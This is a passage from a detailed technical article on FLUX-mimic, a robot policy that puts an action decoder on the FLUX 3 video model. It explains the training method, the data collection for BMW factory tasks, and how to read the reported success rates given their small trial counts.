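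| Future video | 56 frames (11.2 seconds) | 8 frames (1.6 seconds) |
| Action chunk | 45 actions at 15 per second (3 seconds) | 20 actions at 15 per second (1.3 seconds) |
| Features for the decoder | Layer 19 | Every layer |
| Backbone while the decoder trains | Frozen | Also trained |
| Prediction targets in that stage | Actions | Actions and video |

The backbone receives the past frames and an instruction such as "Clip the black cable into the three white clips on the black panel." It then makes one denoising step on the future frames. Since the real future is unknown, this step has to begin with pure noise, as in mimic-video's default setting. The decoder combines the resulting features with the robot's state and denoises the action chunk. The robot carries out the first eight actions, about half a second of movement, before switching to a newer chunk.

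The decoder has as many layers as the backbone, and each decoder layer attends to the features from the corresponding backbone layer. This removes the need to choose a single backbone layer, as mimic-video does. In the first version of their paper, Pai and colleagues noted that layer 19 worked best and that success fell strongly with features from layers near the beginning or the end. They suggested that the model should ideally learn which layer to use. A decoder connected to every layer can do this, and can use different layers for different parts of the calculation. But the backbone has to run to its last layer, whereas mimic-video can stop at layer 19.

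FLUX-mimic also predicts a much shorter future, just long enough to cover the action chunk, which leaves fewer video tokens to process. The predicted video may therefore end before the robot has finished picking up a part, so it cannot serve as a plan for the whole task. This may not matter much, because Mishra and colleagues found that longer predictions made the video follow the requested task better but did not reliably make the robot more successful.

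The description of the decoder changed between July and November. In the launch announcement, Black Forest Labs described "a lightweight action decoder on top of intermediate features" and presented results with both a frozen and a trained backbone. Chisari and colleagues describe a "compact" decoder as deep as the backbone, connected to all its layers and trained together with it. Both descriptions can fit one model, because a network with many layers can still be small if each layer is narrow. Yuan and colleagues, for example, built a 1-billion-parameter decoder with the same structure as a 5-billion-parameter backbone but narrower layers. Neither account of FLUX-mimic gives the decoder's parameter count, and mimic may have changed the design between the two accounts, so the July results don't necessarily apply to the November model.

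### Training on actions and video together

FLUX-mimic's training applies flow matching to two kinds of data at once. The clean value x is either the action chunk or the encoded future video. With ε for the noise and t for its level, the mixing formula is

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The backbone predicts the direction, or velocity, ε − x for the video, and the decoder predicts it for the actions. The total error is

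L_policy = L_action + λ_video · L_video

where L_action and L_video are the average squared errors of the two predictions. Chisari and colleagues set λ_video to 1 in all the main runs. Because each term is an average, the video does not dominate the total merely because it contains far more numbers.

Suppose the clean value for one finger movement is 0.8, its noise is −0.4 and its noise level is 0.3. The decoder receives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 0.44 and should predict −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Suppose also that one number in the encoded video is 0.2, its noise is 0.6 and its noise level is 0.9. The backbone receives 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56 and should predict 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the decoder predicts −1.0 and the backbone predicts 0.1, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, for a total of 0.13. Training then adjusts both networks. The action error changes the backbone too, because the decoder's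 prediction depends on the backbone's features.

The video and actions in the example have different noise levels because the computer draws each level independently. The levels also differ on the robot, where the video stays at pure noise while the actions go from noise to clean. If training always used the same level for both, the decoder would learn to make the last, precise adjustments to an action chunk only with nearly clean video, but would have to make them on the robot with features from pure noise.

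The two noise levels also come from different probability distributions, or schedules, because the same amount of noise hides different amounts of information in video and actions. Neighbouring parts of a video resemble one another, so a network can often recover the picture through heavy noise, while an action chunk has far fewer numbers to compare. Separate schedules let engineers choose which noise levels the network trains on most for each kind of data.

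For video, Chisari and colleagues use a schedule from the Self-Flow paper. It starts from a bell-shaped curve, the logit-normal distribution, whose probability falls to zero at both ends. The Self-Flow version follows this curve up to its peak and then stays flat as far as t = 1. Levels close to pure noise, where the backbone operates on the robot, therefore come up as often in training as those at the peak. For actions, the team took over the schedule of π0.5:

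b ~ Beta(1.5, 1), t_action = 0.999b + 0.001

This schedule draws each level with a probability roughly proportional to its square root, so about 65% of draws are above 0.5. This trains the decoder more on the early steps, which determine the overall course of the movement.

The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, is also higher for the decoder (0.0003) than for the backbone (0.0001). The decoder has to learn its task from scratch, and large changes to the backbone could damage what it learned from video. The team applies weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, only to the decoder, presumably to protect the backbone.

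### Whether to freeze the backbone

Freezing the backbone reduces the compute needed for training, preserves the model's full ability to generate video, and lets decoders for several robots share one copy of the model. Black Forest Labs reports that a decoder on a frozen FLUX 3 outperformed earlier VLAs, a result covered with the other robot tests.

Research on other models mostly favours training the backbone. In *DeVA* (2026), freezing it cut the success rate on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, from 49.6% to 22.4%. In *BridgeWAM* (2026), freezing it cut the average score on LIBERO-Plus from 72.24% to 25.48%. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026), which studies how well video models can infer actions, found that a frozen model with a trained action head performed much worse than one adapted with LoRA.

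FLUX 3 may lose less performance when frozen because its pretraining included all of mimic's industrial recordings. A general video model has to learn what robot hands and car parts look like while it learns to support a decoder, but FLUX 3 had already learned their appearance. The mimic-video experiments fit this explanation, since adapting the backbone to robot video before freezing it raised the success rate. If this explanation is correct, a frozen FLUX 3 might do noticeably worse on parts and robots missing from its training footage.

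LoRA offers a compromise by training small matrices added to the backbone. In *One Prior, Two Dynamics*, small matrices worked nearly as well as ones eight times larger, which suggests that the backbone needs only a limited adjustment. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) uses LoRA early in training to protect the backbone. A new decoder starts with random weights, so the corrections it passes back at first are of little use and could disrupt good video features.

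Mishra and colleagues compared LoRA with full training, and also compared training both parts together with training the backbone first. Training both parts together with LoRA did best on new combinations of tasks. Training the backbone first with LoRA, as mimic-video does, was more robust to changes in noise level and video length. FLUX-mimic trains both parts together but, as far as its paper describes, without LoRA. It relies on the lower learning rate and continued video training to keep the backbone close to its original state.

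### Whether to generate the video

Yuan and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a robot benefits from generating video of what will happen next. They built four versions of one policy on Wan2.2, an open video model with 5 billion parameters. Three learned to predict video during training but differed in how they used that ability when controlling the robot. The fourth was trained on the robot data without video prediction. They tested the policies on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with more than 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

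| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Generates no future video | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Generates no future video and did not train on video | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating the video made little difference on average, while leaving out the video training lowered the average success rate by 8 percentage points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. But the effect of generating video varied widely between tasks. In the plain version of RoboTwin, the policy without future video opened a microwave in 62% of trials, compared with 3% for the policy that generated video and actions together. The joint policy was better at placing a stapler on a pad, succeeding in 85% of trials compared with 77%.

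Yuan and colleagues also tested the policies by having a real robot fold towels. The version without video training succeeded in only 10% of trials, far less often than the other three. π0.5, which was pretrained on data from other robots, had the highest success rate and the shortest completion time. Training on video helped a great deal, but did not make up for the lack of that pretraining.

FLUX-mimic falls between these versions. The Fast-WAM policy that generates no video processes only the current image. FLUX-mimic adds eight future frames as noise and takes one step towards predicting them. Chisari and colleagues do not test what that step adds. In DeVA, using features from several denoising steps raised the success rate from 49.6% to 53.2%, so a few more steps might help a little. Video Prediction Policy 2 instead trains its video model to produce a complete prediction in one step.

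### Whether to predict actions alone

The Fast-WAM results also support FLUX-mimic's joint loss. A demonstration contains only a short list of commands for each moment, but its video records how every object in view moved. Predicting that video gives the backbone much more to learn from the same demonstration and makes it less likely to lose knowledge that the action error alone would not preserve. Chisari and colleagues trained FLUX-mimic on one task with and without the video loss, and found that including it had a large benefit (see the section on testing).

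Joint training does not require a separate decoder. Collins and colleagues argue that a decoder trained from scratch leaves much of the backbone unused, because it can use the backbone's features but not the weights that produced them. In TAPESTRY, they convert each action into a token of the same form as the video tokens and process both with the video network. The conversion adds only 1,280 parameters to a backbone of about 2 billion.

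The team's experiments show that performance depends heavily on training the model in the way the robot will use it. A version trained only to predict video and actions together succeeded in 78% of LIBERO trials when it generated both, but failed almost completely when it had to generate actions without video. The team therefore also trained the model to generate actions alone.

The shared network used by Collins and colleagues also made the robot jitter, a problem that a separate decoder may avoid. A robot's movements should be smooth, but video is full of fine detail and quick changes, and they found that the network added similar detail to the actions in the later denoising steps. They fixed this by generating the whole action chunk in one step. The resulting movements are smooth, but each is roughly the average of all the valid ones, as in the earlier example of the obstacle. Policies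 whose action networks are trained from scratch commonly take 10 to 100 steps without reported jitter. FLUX-mimic's separate decoder, which was never trained to generate video, can likewise use several steps to arrive at one valid movement.

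## Collecting data and teaching a new task

FLUX-mimic's decoder learns a job from recordings of a robot doing it, but few public recordings show factory work. Open X-Embodiment and DROID, two large public collections, mostly cover everyday objects in homes, so mimic and BMW recorded their own data. They also measured how the success rate on one task rises with the hours of demonstrations. Those measurements can be used to check mimic's claim that FLUX-mimic needs far fewer demonstrations.

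### Choosing the tasks

Chisari and colleagues examined car factories and identified about 40 candidate tasks that people there do by hand. They then filtered the list by how much dexterity each task demands, how heavy the parts are and how far the robot has to reach. The results therefore apply to work that suited these robots from the start, and not to manual car assembly in general. The team sorted the tasks it recorded into five categories:

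| Category | What the robot does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cabling | Routes a cable through rigid parts and fixes it at several points | The cable changes shape as it moves |
| Soft parts | Grasps and places foams and gaskets | Contact deforms the part, which affects both the grasp and the placement |
| Insertion | Fits a rigid part into a rigid fixture | Clearances are tight and only some directions of approach work |
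| Assembly | Joins rigid parts, for example with snap fits or screws | The parts have to stay aligned while they touch |
| Kitting | Moves parts from a jumbled bin into set slots | The parts lie differently each time |

Michael Gentner, one of the paper's BMW co-authors, showed Automotive Manufacturing Solutions a typical case, in which a robot places an electronic control unit on a bracket (*How BMW's new centre for physical AI works*). People still do this job at BMW because automating it is too complex or too expensive. The parts do not always lie in the same place, and small tolerances add up. The robot can recover from a bad grasp by trying again, but whether the process is good enough for production depends on the last few millimetres of the placement.

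### What the team recorded

The collection contains 55,217 recordings of 31 tasks, totaling 295.8 hours. About three quarters of that time is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot. The rest comes from people who did the work by hand while wearing cameras.

| | Teleoperated robots | People wearing cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 40,098 | 15,119 |
| Hours | 218.9 | 76.8 |
| Tasks | 20 | 11 that the robot recordings lack, plus some that they share |
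| Contents | Video, robot positions and commands | Video only |
| Parts of FLUX-mimic they can train | Backbone and decoder | Backbone |

The average recording lasts just under 20 seconds. The team concentrated on the four tasks it later used for testing and collected less data for the other 27, which were meant to give the backbone a wider range of parts and movements.

The teleoperated data came from Franka arms with mimic's hands and smaller Trossen arms with two-finger grippers. The people wore gloves with cameras at the wrists and another camera on the torso, so their footage has camera angles similar to the robots'.

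All this video can train the same backbone, but commands for one robot are less useful for training another. A command for a two-finger gripper does not specify what each finger of a human-shaped hand should do. The kind of command also differs, since the Franka policy outputs positions in space and the Trossen policy outputs joint angles. The team therefore trained a separate policy for each robot.

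### What footage without commands can teach

A video of a worker's hands contains no robot commands to compare with the decoder's predictions, so it can't be used to train the decoder. The backbone can still learn from the video because its predictions can be compared with the later frames.

The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes the result as "observational rather than executable knowledge". Footage of a person pressing a foam part into a slot shows how foam bends, but not which motor commands would reproduce the person's movement or whether a particular robot hand could make it.

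Better backbone features can still help the decoder indirectly, and *Ego Guidance* (2026) tested how much. Its policy has a shared backbone with two parts attached, one that predicts actions and another that predicts what the camera will show later. Robot recordings trained both parts, while first-person videos of people trained only the second, so any benefit from those videos to the robot's movements had to come through the backbone.

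Adding raw clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos of people's daily activities, made the policy worse than training on robot data alone, but adding only the quarter with a steady picture and clearly visible hands made it better. In a second experiment, the team increased the amount of human video from zero to 1,500 hours. Success on the standard LIBERO tasks hardly changed, but it rose steadily on LIBERO-Plus, which alters conditions such as the lighting and the layout of objects.

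These findings support mimic's approach, since its footage shows hands working on the right kinds of part. However, the policy in *Ego Guidance* started from a model trained on images and text. FLUX 3 had already learned from a vast amount of general video, so another 77 hours may improve it less.

Unlabelled video may help with tasks that the robot's own demonstrations do not cover. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Nvidia's DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing nine such tasks. The robot's average progress on them rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, with standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the result is promising but far from certain.

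The 11 tasks that mimic recorded only with wearable cameras would suit the same kind of test, but Chisari and colleagues did not try them on a robot. Another option is to record people's movements as well as video. BMW does this in a separate project at its Landshut plant, using motion-capture suits and data gloves (BMW Group, 2026). Software then has to translate the human movements into commands for a robot whose joints differ from a person's.

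### How success rises with each hour

In the data-budget experiment, a robot with two Franka arms and mimic's hands had to pick foam strut covers out of a bin and fill a row of slots from left to right, with the yellow part of each cover facing down. A trial succeeded only if the robot completed the whole task. If it got stuck on one stage for 30 seconds, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

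The team trained three kinds of policy on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of demonstrations. The training sets were nested, so the two-hour set contained the one-hour set plus another hour, and so on. This shows the effect of adding recordings, as an engineer would, without replacing the earlier ones. All three policies used the same sets:

- **FLUX-mimic** started from the FLUX 3 backbone.
- **π0.5** started from the downloadable model, whose published training data include no industrial tasks. It needed a new connection to its action outputs to control mimic's hands.
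- **The single-task policy** was a flow matching model with a pretrained image encoder and no earlier robot training.

Each trained policy had 40 trials, for a total of 720. FLUX-mimic had the highest success rate at every budget. The main results, with ranges calculated from the number of successes, were:

| Hours of demonstrations | Policy | Successes in 40 | Success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
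| 1 | FLUX-mimic | 18 | 45% | 31–60% |
| 1 | Single-task policy | 3 | 7.5% | 3–20% |
| 1 | π0.5 | 1 | 2.5% | 1–13% |
| 2 | FLUX-mimic | 31 | 77.5% | 62–88% |
| 8 | FLUX-mimic | 38 | 95% | 83–98% |
| 32 | FLUX-mimic | 37 | 92.5% | 80–97% |
| 32 | Single-task policy | 28 | 70% | 55–82% |
| 32 | π0.5 | 33 | 82.5% | 68–91% |

The ranges are wide because 40 trials are few. For the two-hour FLUX-mimic policy, the calculation starts by treating every true success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A policy with rate p produces any particular sequence of 31 successes and 9 failures with probability

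p³¹ × (1 − p)⁹

Values of p that make this product larger are more plausible after the trials. Scaling the product's curve so that the area under it is 1 gives the Beta(32, 10) distribution, which Chisari and colleagues also use. Its average is 32/42, or about 76%, and the middle 95% of its area runs from roughly 62% to 88%.

This range accounts for luck in the trials but not in the training. Each score comes from one trained policy, and training again on the same recordings could produce a better or worse one. In a similar experiment on a low-cost arm, Cowling (2026, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*) repeated the training with different random starts. One version of a policy called Diffusion Policy failed all 20 of its trials, which accounted for most of what seemed to be a drop in performance with more data.

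With one hour of data, FLUX-mimic's lead in the trials is too large to be luck. With eight hours, it also clearly beats the single-task policy trained on all 32. FLUX-mimic succeeded 38 times with eight hours of data, compared with 33 times for π0.5 with 32 hours. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time, so FLUX-mimic probably beats π0.5 with a quarter of the data, but the trials don't firmly establish this.

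FLUX-mimic needed somewhere between two and eight hours of demonstrations to pass the score that π0.5 reached with 32 hours. This suggests a four- to sixteenfold saving in demonstrations, a range that includes the tenfold saving mimic-video achieved in simulation.

π0.5 might have done better with a different robot or training recipe. In Cowling's experiment, which used a simple gripper, it was the best of four policies when demonstrations were scarce. It succeeded in 28 of 40 trials after only 25 demonstrations, while ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, succeeded in 11. The recipe made an even larger difference. When Cowling trained π0.5's whole action decoder, it succeeded in 130 of 200 trials, compared with 4 of 110 when he trained only small added matrices. π0.5 had learned mainly from robots with grippers, so its poor start with mimic's hands may be due partly to the unfamiliar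 hardware.

### Deciding whether to record another hour

An engineer can use such a curve to compare the cost of recording with the cost of failures. Suppose a station runs the strut-cover task 500 times per shift, and each failure takes a worker one minute to put right. Suppose also that an hour of usable demonstrations costs three hours of staff time, because people have to reset the parts and discard bad attempts. Under these assumptions, FLUX-mimic's success rates give:

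| Increase in recordings | Staff time to record | Change in success rate | Staff time saved per shift | Shifts until it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 hours | 3 hours | +32.5 points | 2.7 hours | About 1 |
| From 2 to 8 hours | 18 hours | +17.5 points | 1.5 hours | About 12 |
| From 8 to 32 hours | 72 hours | −2.5 points | None | No measured benefit |

The second hour of data is clearly worth collecting, and the next six probably are too. With only 40 trials at each amount of data, the true gain from going from two to eight hours could be as small as 2 points or as large as 33, so recovering the extra time spent could take anywhere from 7 to about 100 shifts. That range is acceptable for a part that stays in production for years, but not for one that changes after a month. Running 160 trials at each amount would roughly halve the uncertainty.

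After eight hours, more recordings of the same kind brought no measurable improvement. But a 5% failure rate still means 25 interventions per shift in this example. The engineer might gain more by recording how to recover from the remaining failures, as mimic did when it trained its earlier policies.

Variety in the training data can also matter more than hours. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that policies performed better with new objects and places when the training data included more objects and places. Adding only more demonstrations of the same objects and places did not have as regular an effect. The BMW curve comes from one task in a test cell with uniform lighting, so it does not show how many hours of data a robot would need to handle a new supplier's covers or work in a darker place.

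The curve will also differ from task to task. With its full training data, for example, FLUX-mimic completed the cable task in only 61% of trials. An engineer starting a new job would therefore have to plot a new curve by recording an hour of data, training and testing the policy, and repeating this until the gains no longer justified the extra work.

### The claim of 30 minutes instead of 30 hours

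In July, mimic claimed that, depending on the task, as little as 30 minutes of robot data can replace 30 hours or more. Neither Robotics 24/7 nor *Mimic Robotics launches FLUX-mimic with Audi tests* (Salivio, 2026) gives a success rate for this claim.

The strut-cover experiment does not support a 60-fold reduction, from 30 hours of demonstrations to 30 minutes. After an hour of demonstrations, the robot still failed more often than it succeeded, and it would probably have done worse with half an hour. The comparison with π0.5 suggests a 4- to 16-fold reduction.

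mimic may have easier tasks for which 30 minutes is enough. But on an easy task, earlier methods can also manage with that little. Cowling's robot had to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red ones. ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 trials after 100 demonstrations, or just under half an hour of recordings. π0.5's 28 successes in 40 came after about seven minutes. A training time is therefore informative only when the task, the success rate and the competing method's result on the same task are known.

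Ye and colleagues also reported that DreamZero, after training on one two-armed robot, adapted to another with 30 minutes of data from 55 recordings. Both robots had two-finger grippers, and the test tasks were simple pick-and-place. The team expects robots with more joints to need more data, because the relationship between a movement in the video and the commands that produce it is more complicated. This would apply to mimic's hands, although video of people may be more useful for them because they are shaped like human hands.

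### A task the backbone has not seen

The hours in the strut-cover experiment include only the demonstrations used to train the policy. FLUX 3's pretraining included mimic's industrial recordings, so the backbone of the policy trained on one hour had already learned from video of the other 31 hours, but without the robot commands.

Black Forest Labs says FLUX-mimic needs few demonstrations because "the expensive part is done before the robot ever moves." For the strut covers, however, part of that preparation involved many hours of robot movement. π0.5 and the single-task policy had no such prior exposure to the task, so the experiment can't separate how much of FLUX-mimic's lead came from general video and how much from familiarity with these parts.

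A task missing from the backbone's training could take more demonstrations than the curve suggests. MoveTheNeedle.news, in its report on the study, also calls the amount of practice needed for an unseen job an open question.

There are also ways to reduce the work of teaching a new task. The team trained the policies in this experiment on strut covers alone, but a factory could start with a decoder that had already learned other tasks on the same robot. Chisari and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on varied robot demonstrations reduced the number needed for a new task. Workers could also film the new job with wearable cameras before a robot was available, but using that footage would require further training of the backbone.

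To measure directly how much robot time a new task takes, mimic could choose a part it has never filmed and build the same curve with the existing backbone. Repeating the test after adding a few hours of wearable footage would show how much robot time such footage saves.

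## Testing how often the robot succeeds

mimic has released two sets of success rates for FLUX-mimic. The first accompanied the launch in July 2026 and covers one task. The second is in the BMW paper from November, and covers four tasks on a robot with mimic's hands and two on a robot with grippers.

### The July test

mimic tested a preview version of FLUX-mimic on a real robot that had to pick up soft parts and put them in set places, a job called soft-part kitting. Air Street's *FLUX 3: from video generation to robot control* (2026) gives these results:

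| Policy | How mimic trained it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX-mimic | On a mix of data, with no extra training for this task | 95% |
| Flow matching policy | Heavily on this task | 70% |
| π0.5 | On the same mix of data as FLUX-mimic | 55% |

Air Street is an investor in Black Forest Labs, as its article states, and it was passing on mimic's own measurements.

Humanoid.Guide's *FLUX-mimic* also reports the 95%, achieved "with no task-specific fine-tuning". This means that mimic did not fine-tune the policy specifically for kitting, but the training data probably still included kitting demonstrations, as it did in November, when a single policy learned all the test tasks together.

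It is unclear what the percentages mean. Black Forest Labs' chart caption calls them each model's "median success rate across 20 autonomous trials". But if every trial either succeeded or failed, 19 successes and one failure would give a median of 100%, not 95%. The caption may use "median" loosely for the share of trials that succeeded, in which case the three policies succeeded 19, 14 and 11 times. Alternatively, each trial may have received a partial score, such as the share of slots filled correctly. In that case, as many as nine of the 20 trials could have failed completely and the median could still be 95%.

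All three figures are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with counting successes in 20 trials. Partial scores for a row of ten slots could also produce them, but a count of successes is more likely because the November rates for soft-part kitting, which count completed tasks, are similar.

### Results with frozen backbones

mimic also ran the kitting test with frozen backbones. FLUX-mimic "remained competitive", according to Air Street, and Black Forest Labs reports that it still outperformed earlier VLAs. π0.5 never completed the task.

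In the FLUX-mimic half of this result, the decoder could not change FLUX 3's features, so they must already have contained much of the information the robot needed about the parts and its hands. This tests the features more directly than recognising objects in images does, because the decoder had to produce movements that worked.

The failure of π0.5 is harder to interpret. If the July version of FLUX 3 had already been trained on mimic's industrial recordings, as the November version had, its training data included these parts and hands, while π0.5's frozen backbone could not adapt to them. To separate the effect of those recordings from that of video pretraining, mimic could freeze a FLUX 3 trained without them, or train π0.5's backbone on them before freezing it.

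### The November test

Chisari and colleagues tested four tasks on two Franka arms with mimic's hands:

- **Control unit assembly:** The robot takes an electronic control unit from a box and mounts it on an aluminium bracket.
- **Fixture insertion:** The robot places a black fixture on a jig, picks up a metal control unit and inserts it into the fixture.
- **Soft-part kitting:** The robot picks foam strut covers from a bin and fills a row of slots.
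- **Cable routing:** The robot lays a cable along a door panel and presses it into three clips.

The first two tasks were also tested on Trossen arms with two-finger grippers, at a different location. FLUX-mimic and π0.5 each had one policy per robot, which learned all of that robot's tasks and received a written instruction for the current one. The single-task policies used flow matching.

The team ran each task from a set of starting arrangements, with the parts in different positions and orientations, and divided the trials equally among them. Cable routing had 18 trials, three from each of six arrangements, and every other task had 20, four from each of five. As in the data-budget experiment, a trial was a success if the robot completed the whole task without getting stuck on any stage for 30 seconds. The robot could therefore miss a grasp, try again and still succeed, and the scores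 don't measure how quickly it worked.

The results on the Franka arms with hands were:

| Task | Single-task policy | π0.5 | FLUX-mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit assembly | 50% (10 of 20) | 0% (0 of 20) | 85% (17 of 20) |
| Fixture insertion | 35% (7 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) | 85% (17 of 20) |
| Soft-part kitting | 70% (14 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) | 100% (20 of 20) |
| Cable routing | 55.6% (10 of 18) | 5.6% (1 of 18) | 61.1% (11 of 18) |
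| Average | 52.6% | 27.6% | 82.8% |

On the Trossen arms with grippers, FLUX-mimic and π0.5 had the same average:

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX-mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Control unit assembly | 60% (12 of 20) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| Fixture insertion | 60% (12 of 20) | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

Counting only complete successes doesn't show how far a robot got before it failed. In control unit assembly with the hands, π0.5 placed the metal piece and picked up the control unit, but could not fit it precisely enough, so it scored zero. Partial credit for each stage would have put its score much closer to the others. But complete success matters more to a factory, because a worker has to finish whatever the robot leaves undone.

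Long tasks also lower the success rate. If the three cable clips were equally difficult and independent, a policy that completed 61.1% of trials would secure each clip about 85% of the time, since 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.61.

The test cell's uniform lighting and background make the comparison between policies fairer, since a change in light can't lower one policy's score, but they also leave out much of what varies in a factory. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested policies under normal and deliberately altered conditions in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Policies pretrained on many other tasks clearly beat single-task policies on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of the 16 under altered ones. This shows that a uniform cell can hide differences that would matter in use, though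 the same may not hold for FLUX-mimic, because the policies in that study learned from robot demonstrations and not from a video model.

### What 20 trials can establish

The clearest result in the BMW paper comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what it contributes. Chisari and colleagues trained two versions of FLUX-mimic from the same pretrained backbone, on the same demonstrations, and updated the backbone's weights in both. One version learned to predict video and actions together, and the other only actions. In soft-part kitting, the version trained on both succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, and the actions-only version succeeded in 13 of 20.

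To judge whether luck could explain this gap, suppose that the video loss made no difference. The seven failures could then have fallen in any of the 40 trials. The chance that the first failure belonged to the action-only version is 20/40. Given that, the chance for the second is 19/39, for the third 18/38, and so on. The chance that all seven did is

20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 × 15/35 × 14/34 ≈ 0.4%

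If the gap were due only to luck, all seven failures could just as easily have occurred in the other version, so the chance of a gap this large in either direction is about 0.8% (Fisher's exact test). Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation.

In cable routing, FLUX-mimic succeeded 11 times and the single-task policy 10 times, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. With 21 successes in total, the two policies could not have tied, so a gap of one is the smallest possible and is no evidence that either policy is better.

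The same calculation for the main comparisons gives:

| Comparison | Successes | Chance of a gap at least this large between equal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Kitting with hands: with and without video loss | 20 and 13 of 20 | 0.8% |
| Fixture insertion with hands: FLUX-mimic and single-task policy | 17 and 7 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Kitting with hands: FLUX-mimic and single-task policy | 20 and 14 of 20 | 2% |
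| Assembly with hands: FLUX-mimic and single-task policy | 17 and 10 of 20 | 4% |
| Cable routing with hands: FLUX-mimic and single-task policy | 11 and 10 of 18 | 100% |
| Assembly with grippers: FLUX-mimic and π0.5 | 10 and 12 of 20 | 75% |
| Fixture insertion with grippers: FLUX-mimic and π0.5 | 14 and 12 of 20 | 74% |

A chance of 4% is weaker evidence than it seems, because luck can be expected to produce a few gaps of that size across many comparisons. The evidence for the overall lead with the hands is much stronger. Across the four tasks, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 65 of 78 trials and the single-task policies in 41. Luck would produce a gap that large far less than once in a thousand such tests.

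On the Trossen arms, each model succeeded in 24 of 40 trials. This tie is less informative because, with so few trials, either model's true success rate could be about 20 percentage points higher than the other's. Reliably detecting the difference between a 50% and a 60% success rate would take nearly 400 trials of each model.

A policy that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials in a row, so a perfect score also doesn't rule out failures. In the data-budget experiment, FLUX-mimic failed three of 40 trials after training only on kitting, with the full 32 hours of data.

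Other research groups have run larger tests. The TRI LBM Team ran 50 real-world trials of each policy per task and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. It tried to make its tasks hard enough that policies would succeed only about half the time, because two policies that almost always succeed are hard to tell apart. Cowling's comparison of four policies on one task took 1,340 scored trials, according to Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026).

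The Toyota group's real trials were also blind and randomised, so the people running the robot did not know which policy was controlling it. People place the parts and may have to decide whether a robot is stuck, and their expectations can influence both. Random order also prevents one policy from getting all the trials after a camera has shifted or a part has worn. Chisari and colleagues do not mention either precaution. Leaving them out could not plausibly turn 7 successes into 17, but it could affect the closer results.

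### What the video loss contributes

The ablation removes only the video loss from training, so it supports a more specific conclusion than the comparison with π0.5. Without that loss, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 13 of 20 kitting trials, compared with 14 for the single-task policy and 15 for π0.5. It still had the FLUX 3 backbone, with everything learned from video in pretraining, but showed no measurable advantage over the other two policies on this task.

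Training on actions alone may have caused the backbone to lose some of what it had learned. The frozen-backbone result from July fits this explanation, since a frozen backbone cannot lose anything. Joint training also helps the network learn more from each demonstration, which could account for the gap too. The ablation does not distinguish between these explanations, but testing a frozen backbone on the same trials would help.

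The team trained each version once, so an unusually good or bad training run could explain part of the gap. The ablation also covers only soft-part kitting. The video loss might matter less for fixture insertion, where the parts are rigid, or more for cable routing, where the cable changes shape.

### What else differed between the methods

FLUX-mimic's lead over π0.5 with the hands is very large, but much more than the type of pretraining differed between them.

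As in the data-budget experiment, FLUX 3 had already trained on video of the test tasks. π0.5 had learned mainly from robots with grippers, and its published training data included no industrial tasks. The results suggest that the hands seriously handicapped π0.5, which failed all 20 assembly trials with them but succeeded in 12 of 20 with grippers. With the hands, it also did worse on three of the four tasks than the small single-task policy, which had no earlier robot training. Because π0.5 adapted so badly, FLUX-mimic's lead over it is weak evidence for the value of video pretraining. The single-task policy is the more demanding comparison on this robot, and FLUX-mimic's average was 30 points higher.

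FLUX-mimic's results changed in the opposite direction, from 17 successes in 20 assembly trials with the hands to 10 in 20 with the grippers. The two robots also had different arms, locations and control methods, so the grippers may not be the reason for the drop. But if video pretraining alone explained the lead over π0.5, some of the lead should have remained on the second robot.

The team trained every policy until it stopped improving, but the training recipes also differed. π0.5 followed its developer's recipe, with 64 examples per training step, while FLUX-mimic used 256 and the single-task policies used 384. It is also unclear whether FLUX-mimic's decoder learned from more tasks than π0.5 did, because Chisari and colleagues write in one place that they trained the policy on their industrial pretraining dataset, and in another that they trained the decoder only on recordings of the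 test tasks.

π0.5's scores on soft-part kitting give some idea of how much such choices might matter. It scored 55% in July, 75% in the November test and 82.5% in the data-budget experiment, where it learned that task alone. Luck may explain part of the spread, but π0.5's best result is much closer to FLUX-mimic's than its July result is.

Pai and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of video pretraining by putting the same kind of decoder on both a video model and an image-text model. A similar test for FLUX-mimic would need a third policy that used the same decoder and demonstrations as FLUX-mimic, but had an image-text backbone also trained on the industrial recordings. A fourth policy, with a FLUX 3 backbone that had never been trained on those recordings, would show how much general video contributes.

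### Newer models

Physical Intelligence has since introduced π0.7, a successor to π0.5. Its training data include failed attempts by robots and videos of people at work, so this newer VLA also learns from some of the material that mimic presents as an advantage of video models. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that π0.7 folded clothes with industrial arms after learning the task on smaller machines. π0.5 lacked that kind of transfer between robots in the BMW tests. Neither the July nor the November test included π0.7, so FLUX-mimic's lead is over an older VLA.

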